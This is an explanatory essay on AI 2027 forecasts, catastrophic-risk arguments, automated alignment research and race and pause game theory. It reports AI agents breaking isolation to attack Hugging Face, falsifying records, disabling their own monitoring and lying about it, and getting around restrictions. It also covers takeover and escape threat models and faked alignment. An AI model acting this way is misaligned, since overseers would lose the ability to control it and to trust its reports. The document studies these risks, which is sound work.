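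Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient would have passed to 18 others would reach only one, and anything less contagious would die out. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would make a secret worldwide infection harder still. He also expects AI to help defenders remove the security flaws that attackers exploit, and to help people resist manipulation. Even imperfect defences could deter an AI already in a strong position, if its attack had a high chance of partly failing.

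The defence Buterin proposes works only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local authorities responsible for security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not persuade people that they need no defences. In the race ending, the first condition has failed by 2030. His argument is therefore a stronger case for keeping power spread out before then than for thinking people could survive once one AI runs everything. It also depends on some of the other powerful AIs staying on people's side, but in the story the American and Chinese systems join forces.

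Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning about superintelligence, finds the scenario too hopeful. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls the race ending the only realistic path and thinks the slowdown requires "wildly optimistic miracles". He expects that political leaders would probably treat misalignment as a management problem and ask for better oversight, without accepting that they needed a fundamentally different kind of AI. He also argues that if one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and if both stopped, developers would take their models elsewhere.

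Harms adds that Agent-4's training data would have included *AI 2027*, so Agent-4 would know that a committee might shut it down and would prepare by escaping its data centres. This depends on Agent-4 being able to escape and having a strong enough reason to take the risk.

Buterin and Harms disagree about how easily a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but neither finds the slowdown ending reassuring. Buterin objects that even if the committee chooses well, humanity's survival depends on one superintelligent system staying aligned.

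### The scenario against events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the descriptive predictions were on track. The table adds some results from later in 2026.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
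| Leading company's annual revenue at $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months among American companies |
| Coding agents transform programming in early 2026 | Happened on time |
| China starts merging its AI companies in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
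| Chinese models about 6 months behind | About 7 months behind |

The grade for time horizons depended on whether progress was compared with the original curve, which contained an error, or a corrected one. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve, which led to superhuman coders in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the original.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. The year 2027 lies 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication, and dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months.

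Second Thoughts objected that this average hid the most important number, the speed-up that AI gave to research, which the AI Futures Project itself estimated at only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. The 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in practice. The AI Futures Project replied that its starting estimate had been too high. When it wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools. AI's contribution had grown substantially during 2025, but only to about the level the project had assumed for the start of the year.

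By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario was most wrong about public attention, since a survey the project was using had shown no rise in how important people considered AI. The project also thought that leading companies had not reached the level of security in the scenario, because they could not yet protect themselves against their own AI agents.

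The estimate of research speed-up then went from being the weakest result to the strongest. In autumn 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which was five months ahead of the scenario.

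That conclusion is fragile because METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. If AI's share is 80% on a logarithmic scale (so an overall figure of 2 becomes 2^0.8, or about 1.7), its contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times. The scenario has software progress running 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. Software makes up about half of AI progress in the story, so overall progress would be roughly 1.45 times as fast. METR's range is therefore consistent with actual progress being well ahead of the scenario or behind it.

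Most other forecasters had expected slower progress. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over the previous 18 months AI experts and especially superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had been too cautious, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* has been a fairly good guide to the speed of AI progress and a poorer one to politics in China. Its record so far supports the first two premises. The misaligned Agent-4, the committee's choice and the extinction are all set in the future, and accurate revenue forecasts are little evidence about any of them.

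### How the AI Futures Model changed the dates

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its old forecasts with the AI Futures Model. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

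That change came partly from new measurements by METR and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. At his estimated four months per doubling, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months. In a reply for the AI Futures Project, Lifland described his largest remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo as a "pure vibes-level difference".

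In August they added a second method, which avoids having to choose a time horizon. It starts with *u*, how many times as fast AI makes programmers, and assumes that the gain above normal speed, *u* − 1, keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought the Automated Coder would correspond to a speed of 20 times, which gives

*time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (u − 1))*

| Speed of programmers in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
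|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2 times (his median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 times (average in an April survey of Anthropic staff) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, so the three-year spread is hard to narrow. A third method extrapolates company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, but the authors admitted that they might unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen some results before settling on his inputs.

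The August update also made the forecasts explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks a slowdown is likely would therefore expect later dates than it gives.

METR's autumn report then showed a larger speed-up than the model had predicted. Even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. By November 10, all the forecasters expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

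Several simpler calculations supported the change. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for automated work gave late 2027. Employees' reports of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. They called METR's report the largest influence on their new forecasts, so an error in it would affect many of these dates. The forecasts had moved later during 2025 before moving earlier in 2026. Under their model, the latest evidence had a probability of less than 4%, so the model itself probably needs changing, not just its inputs.

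### AI 2040

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding both of the original endings, written as a story. The United States and China make a deal to prevent an intelligence explosion, and each can check that the other is keeping it. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, after years of work on alignment and on spreading power more widely. This slowdown starts before anybody has built the dangerous system, whereas the one in *AI 2027* depends on a committee reacting to an emergency. The plan would still transform society. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

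Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list, and much of the criticism concerned whether politicians would ever adopt it. One reader objected that the plan needs political leaders to accept the AI safety movement's view of superintelligence by 2028, and thought it left out a simpler and more popular response, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that policymakers would find such a strange document persuasive.

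A consultant the project paid to criticise drafts objected to mixing forecast with advice. In the story, humanity hands control of the world to AI in 2040, and readers can't tell whether the authors want this or merely think it the best politically possible outcome. The consultant also feared that treating US-China rivalry as the natural starting point would make a race more likely, even though fear of disruption at home might make both governments cautious.

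## Why might rapid progress end in catastrophe?

Very capable AI is not automatically dangerous. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, but it can act only on a chessboard.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that to cause a catastrophe on its own, an AI would need more than capability. It would also need freedom to act without approval, access to things that matter in the real world, persistence, strategic skill, and weak safeguards around it. Extinction would require still more, because people live in scattered places and very different conditions, and some might survive even an unprecedented disaster. Evidence for one step, such as AI's skill at hacking, doesn't show that the later steps would follow.

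A popular argument holds that chimpanzees' survival now depends on humans because we are more intelligent, and that ours could similarly come to depend on more intelligent AI. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith finds this suggestive but incomplete in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas developers can shape the AI they build.

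### Misaligned systems that gain power

MIRI's *The Problem* gives the usual reason to expect conflict with a misaligned AI. It argues that, for almost any goal, an AI is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, has more resources and keeps its present goal. An AI that plans well could therefore resist shutdown without fearing death or disliking anyone. But other motives could outweigh these incentives, and a system with no long-term goals might not have them at all.

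Carlsmith turned this idea into an argument with six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science and military strategy, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what it could do with more power.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
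3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause enormous harm, say over $1 trillion worth.
5. Their power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its own.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The third premise depends on misaligned systems being useful, because nobody would knowingly release an AI that was obviously useless or hostile. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are more intelligent than people and will design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment. During a pandemic, someone would use them even knowing they might one day seize power. After that, anyone who refused would lose to competitors who used them.

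The fifth premise is hard to satisfy, because an AI that seeks power still has to get it. It would face the computer security of its time, other AI systems, and people trying to stop it. Carlsmith thinks people might well contain a series of increasingly serious failures. But a misaligned AI, unlike radioactive contamination from a nuclear accident, could work out how to stop the people trying to contain it.

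### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

The argument starts from how developers make AI. Engineers write the training procedure, but that procedure produces inner workings that nobody fully understands. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced a taste for sugar. That taste once guided people to nourishing food, but after they invented sweets, it also led them to food that was less nourishing. Training may similarly give an AI drives that produce good behaviour in the laboratory but different behaviour once the AI has new options.

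Yudkowsky and Soares think people won't get enough attempts at aligning AI, because developers have to align it before it is powerful enough to kill them, and the alignment then has to hold in conditions they could not safely test. The online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this the fundamental difficulty (quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), and MIRI calls it the "first critical try". Adler's review, which shares the book's title, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is impossible.

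Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that current training may produce strange drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would probably ruin the world. But he disagrees that AI needs such goals. Developers could aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to take certain actions, much as an honest accountant refuses to embezzle even if he doesn't share the company's ambitions. This leaves more room for error. Similarly, image-recognition systems make mistakes that no person would, but they are reliable enough for many uses.

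Carlsmith also argues that if an AI's misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations is evidence that alignment is hard, then good behaviour in such situations is evidence that it is easier. MIRI answers that an AI can act docile when convenient without being docile. Carlsmith concedes that an AI might fake good behaviour, or find a harmful action that its prohibitions don't cover, and he calls relying on strange drives in smarter-than-human AI "extremely dangerous". He would rather use moderately capable systems to help make the next generation safe. When he wrote the essay, he was about to join Anthropic, which hopes to do this.

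The two sides disagree most about how well safety methods will carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter compares AI to a dragon, arguing that experience with a harmless baby can't guarantee control of an adult that could burn down the city, even if it takes ten years to grow up. A critic replies that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions proves little until someone explains which differences matter.

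The defender of the dragon argument supposes that two dozen things change when AI becomes able to take over. Researchers see early signs of 12 and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. If each surprise independently has a 5% chance of defeating the safety measures, the measures survive all six 74% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, they survive less than 2% of the time. No one has measured the actual chance per surprise. The critic accepts that the problem is much worse if AI is hiding its aims, because then its failures would appear only when it expected to win.

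The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book requires that nearly every attempt to build superintelligence with current methods would end in catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some systems fail badly enough to cause one, so a good objection to the book may not refute his argument.

### A small group that seizes power

Even if alignment were solved, whoever controls superintelligence could use it to take over, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as a separate danger. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check. Rapid progress would also make a small lead more valuable. If AI progress were ten times as fast, a company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

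The group would still have to turn its lead into control of weapons, factories or government, and then keep that control. Dictatorships have often ended when a ruler died, allies changed sides or another country intervened. AI could keep enforcing a ruler's orders after the ruler's death, and AI guards might never change sides. A foreign rival with comparable AI could still intervene, so permanent rule probably requires a lead over the rest of the world.

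### Weapons that arrive before defences

AI could also help people invent weapons, such as engineered pathogens, faster than others can prepare for them. An attacker needs only one weapon that works. Even if AI designs a vaccine at the same time as the pathogen, the vaccine may still take months to arrive, because it has to pass trials and then reach billions of people.

Attackers face physical delays too, because they need materials, equipment and skill to turn a design into a weapon. Defences that work against many threats, such as the cleaner indoor air that Buterin favours, could be ready in advance. This route to catastrophe requires fewer assumptions about AI than a machine takeover, since the AI only has to help a human attacker. But it is harder to show that mass death would lead to extinction or permanent collapse.

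### What speed adds

Carlsmith's argument does not require rapid progress, but he thinks speed makes the danger worse by leaving less time to learn from failures. For each of three pieces of safety work, the table shows how long the AI progress made while people finished it would have taken at the old pace.

| Safety work | Progress meanwhile at 3 times the old pace | Progress meanwhile at 10 times the old pace |
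|---|---|---|
| Six-week investigation | 4 months | 14 months |
| Six-month trial of a new safeguard | 18 months | 5 years |
| Two-year study of how AI affects its users | 6 years | 20 years |

If AI progressed at ten times its old pace, a two-year study would describe systems that were behind by what used to be two decades of progress. Some responses to a failure can be much quicker, such as withdrawing a product, which a company can do in a day if it knows what has gone wrong.

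More time helps only if people use it well. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, but emissions continued. Carlsmith also warns that failures may become rarer even though the underlying problem remains. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. A more capable AI would be better at telling which lies those are, so developers might wrongly conclude that they had fixed the problem.

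Sienicki and Sienicki point out that control can remain adequate even while capability grows faster than people's ability to control it, because safeguards may have a margin to spare. Rapid progress uses up that margin sooner, and people may not know how large it was.

Rapid progress would also push people out of checking AI, so developers would have to rely on other AI to do it. Conitzer compares this with a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already defer to simple programs about familiar decisions, people would find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI's assessment that an even more capable one was trustworthy.

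### Can AI do the safety research too?

If AI speeds up research, it could speed up safety research too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the best evidence that this is possible. In the study, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model on one chip for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

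For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)*

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. A method had to improve results on every test to score above zero, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a quirk of a single test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

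The top method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the gains carried over to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

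Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. In some cases the agents had secretly used test data or disguised a step that broke the rules.

Chen and colleagues chose problems with clear scores partly because of a warning from the AI Security Institute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could convince everyone that a dangerous AI was safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research was trying to deceive anyone.

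Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. At every step, someone has to combine the evidence into one probability that the new system isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean putting the system in a position to do great harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable.

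Combining the evidence is also difficult, because studies can share a mistaken assumption. Suppose that ten studies each find a new AI safe. Each had an 80% chance of this result if the AI is safe and a 20% chance if it isn't, and safe and unsafe seemed equally likely beforehand. If the studies are independent, the chance that the AI is unsafe falls to about one in a million. Now suppose that all ten share an assumption with a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, each study has an 80% chance of finding the AI safe whether or not it is. The chance that the AI is unsafe is then about 9%, and more studies of the same kind would barely reduce it.

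Human research has these weaknesses too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to catch, partly because training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers miss. AIs doing research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that lets the model being tested recognize the test. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they produce more work than people can read. In most sciences, later results eventually expose such errors, but here they might be exposed only after a misaligned superintelligence is released.

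Chen and colleagues have shown that AI can make quick progress on faults that people already know how to measure. This doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument concerns faults that nobody can measure. Research on making AI more capable is better suited to this kind of quick progress, because most of it already comes with clear scores. Automation could therefore speed up capability research more than safety research, even at a company that devoted equal effort to both.

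Bowkis and colleagues think the problem may be solvable. AI might learn good judgement from easier tasks, or people might divide a hard judgement into parts that they can check. Neither method yet works reliably for this purpose. Conitzer thinks automated alignment research would be better than nothing if an intelligence explosion were going to happen anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". Once people had built the AI that took over the research, they would do no more alignment work themselves.

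### What happened in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed AI agents breaking rules outside staged experiments. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

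The agents had already found a way to work out the answers, so they did not need to steal them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer, which they wrongly assumed would check how they had got the answers. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the time joined in anyway. One refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to the LessWrong version of the report. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsified entries.

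In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, usually by getting around a restriction instead of stopping. American government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

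These may be early cases of the misalignment Carlsmith described. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might have altered a test. Cotra expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take control of its research. Governments and armed forces that had come to depend on the company's AI might then lose control too. Cotra fears that later groups of agents would hide better, so this attack could be the last clear warning.

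The other interpretation is that the agents were too persistent and the tests were badly contained. OpenAI suggested "benign" over-persistence as a possible cause of the monitoring incidents, though it said it had no satisfying explanation. A commenter on Cotra's post similarly suggests that the agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated with each other and misled the scorer because doing so helped them finish the task. Another commenter asks why OpenAI didn't run the test on machines not connected to the internet.

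The two interpretations overlap, because developers did not intend their agents to cheat, which makes over-persistence a mild form of misalignment. Whether the agents had any aim beyond their tasks matters more. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, which an agent pursuing only its own score would not do. But other agents had told at least one of these volunteers that it had no score left to lose. And in the cases the investigators saw, agents that discussed falsifying records aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

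Finding out which training runs encouraged this behaviour would help to settle the matter. METR wants independent investigators to examine that question after such incidents, and these investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity.

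Neither interpretation shows what superhuman systems would do. Agents that misbehave to get a test score may never develop lasting ambitions, and better isolation might have stopped these agents. But safeguards that can contain today's agents may not contain much more capable ones. The incidents do show that AI can break important rules without wanting power, and that developers sometimes overestimate how well they have contained it.

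### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that sudden gains in capability would bring sudden power. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI's importance to that of electricity and the internet, but argue that people will adopt it gradually and can stay in control of it. Adoption is slow because a new method has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work. Hospitals, banks and power companies are especially slow to trust new systems with serious decisions, and regulators often insist on caution.

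Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI has power only if people give it power or fail to stop it from taking some. Engineers already know many ways to limit a system they don't fully trust, such as giving it only the access it needs, recording what it does, requiring human approval for serious actions, and installing automatic cut-offs. An AI that interpreted its instructions in disastrous ways would probably fail in minor jobs first, so nobody would put it in charge of a power grid. They also think defences against misuse belong mainly outside the AI model, for example in email filters that block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

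This is a good argument against a takeover of the physical world within weeks. Cotra's own scenario ends with governments and armed forces depending on AI, and that dependence would take time. Most of the safeguards that failed in 2026 were also ordinary ones, which developers can improve.

The argument that slow adoption limits the danger is much weaker inside an AI company. The developer of a new model can put thousands of copies to work the same day, with access to its code, its computers and the training of the next model, without approval from customers or an outside regulator. The Hugging Face attack also shows that agents can take access that nobody gave them. If AI progress sped up inside the company, slow adoption elsewhere would delay the damage but would not correct a misaligned system already helping to design its successor. The delay would help only if people noticed the problem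 in time.

### Could it happen slowly?

In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might lose control without any coup, attack or sudden leap in AI. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled most of these roles better and more cheaply, companies and states could neglect people's interests and still prosper.

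People could lose power even if no AI disobeyed anyone, and each decision to replace people with AI might be sensible. A company that kept its human managers could lose to one that replaced them with AI, and a government might hesitate to limit the AI businesses that paid most of its taxes. Losses in one area would also make losses elsewhere harder to reverse, because people with less economic power would have less political influence.

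States funded by oil are a rough comparison, since many depend little on their citizens' taxes and give them little say in government. But Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. Citizens could vote for a share of AI's wealth and for keeping control of important decisions, if they acted while their votes still had power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI is not disempowerment as long as people can realistically take them back.

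So catastrophe does not strictly require speed. Gradual disempowerment would happen through the same slow adoption that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor. A slow process gives people many more chances to notice and change course, but it may never produce an emergency alarming enough to make them do so.

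## Would governments or developers slow down in time?

The third premise of the argument for existential risk is that nobody slows development when danger signs appear. By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies, many of their employees and some politicians were saying that a slowdown might be necessary. Defenders of the premise therefore have to explain why people who want to slow down would fail or act too late.

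### The incentive to race

People often describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing but both would be better off if neither did. Some participants at the FAR.AI event in October 2026 disputed this, so Conitzer checked it with a simple game.

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a benefit of 1 to that player only and causes expected damage *d*, which both players suffer equally. If the damage from two projects adds up, a player's payoffs are as follows.

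| | The other player starts | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2*d* | 1 − *d* |
| Hold back | −*d* | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − *d*, so a self-interested player starts whenever *d* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*d*, which is worse than if neither had started when *d* is above ½. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *d* is between ½ and 1. At ¾, for example, both players start and each loses ½. If *d* is below ½, both gain when both start. If *d* is above 1, starting hurts even the player who does it, so neither starts, even without an agreement.

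The damage from two projects might not add up, though. If recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, a second project adds no danger, and each player gets 1 − *d* when both start. With *d* at 1.5, a player whose rival holds back should hold back too, because 0 is better than −0.5. But a player whose rival has already started should also start, because −0.5 is better than −1.5. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, a situation game theorists call a Stag Hunt.

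Conitzer compares this to two neighbours sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles and the house burns down, the other gained nothing by sitting in the dark. Absurdly, both could end up lighting candles out of habit, if they had always lit small ones and the shops now sold only large ones. AI companies similarly got used to pushing ahead when their systems were less dangerous.

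Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. The table adds a middle case, in which the second project causes half as much extra damage as the first.

| | Second project doubles the damage | Second project adds half | Second project adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain from starting | *d* below ½ | *d* below ⅔ | *d* below 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | ½ to 1 | ⅔ to 1 | never |
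| Racing and restraint both stable | never | 1 to 2 | above 1 |
| Holding back is always better | above 1 | above 2 | never |

A Prisoner's Dilemma requires *d*, the expected damage divided by the benefit to whoever starts, to be less than 1. People who think recursive self-improvement would probably kill everyone assume a much larger *d*, and at that level restraint is stable if the players trust each other enough. If a second project adds no further damage, holding back is the better choice when the chance that the other player also holds back is more than 1 ÷ *d*. That threshold is two thirds when *d* is 1.5 and a tenth when *d* is 10.

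This is encouraging only if the players agree about the danger. A company that puts *d* at ¼ will start regardless of what its rivals believe, and rivals who are more worried may then see little reason to hold back. Restraint is also harder with more players. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would is only about 60%.

### When delay makes AI safer

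Holding back is worth the effort only if people can use the extra time to reduce the danger. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models when they can. The takeoff in the model begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it takes 18 months. The danger of catastrophe at any moment is

*danger per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)*

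where *h* is the danger of having the current AI in use, *k* is the danger of training a stronger one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* rise with capability. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been.

During a pause, the speed of progress is zero and safety knowledge grows, but people spend more months with the AI they already have. If the amount of computing power stays fixed meanwhile, a pause lowers the total risk when

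*monthly danger of the current AI < 0.086 × danger still ahead*

The 0.086 is the monthly growth in safety knowledge. The danger still ahead is the sum of the monthly dangers from now until the takeoff ends. Gan's settings give the following results for a single country with no rival.

| Start of pause | Monthly danger of the current AI | Highest danger at which a pause helps |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the takeoff | 0.2% | 12% |
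| Month 15 | 5% | 9% |
| Month 17 | 18% | 6% |

At the start of the takeoff, nearly all the danger lies ahead, and new safety knowledge reduces all of it. By month 17, little of the takeoff remains, and a pause adds months with an AI almost as dangerous as the final one. Moving all the research chips to safety work then would roughly double the rate of learning, but it would still be too late. This matters for premise 3 because a government that waits for clear signs of danger is likely to act near the end of the takeoff. A developer could avoid much of the problem by switching the dangerous AI off, but the model doesn't include that option.

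In Gan's model, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause at the start cuts this to 40%. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the rate of safety learning to match them, so the model can't be used as evidence that pauses work. It is more useful for showing how the result changes when a rival country is also building AI.

In Gan's main example, the rival is six months behind the leader. The rival initially gets 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. This becomes harder as the gap closes, so the rival would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. In the first column, the danger ends when one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because it can then block the other's project. In the second, both projects continue to completion.

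| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| The leader does little capability research and much more safety research throughout | 41% | 86% |
| The leader caps its own monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| The leader's researchers must use older AI | 87% | 97% |

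In the first column, the last two policies carry more risk than an open race. Each would lower the leader's risk if the leader had no rival. But they slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, so the rival catches up just when both countries have their most dangerous systems. Which column applies matters even more than which policy is chosen. A one-sided pause cuts the risk by nearly two thirds if the winner can make the loser's AI safe, but hardly at all if it can't.

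### Why a pause agreement gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, each may be tempted to continue in secret. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race, which is also what a cheat gets if caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

*chance of being caught ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1) = 32%*

Monitoring has to reach that level before a cheating country can catch up, and the time available shrinks as the pause goes on. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more of it. A cheating country would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Inspectors therefore have to work faster and spend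 more. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement.

| Change to the example | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Rival also matches the leader's safety research | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it never starts |
| Rival has as much computing power as the leader | it never starts |

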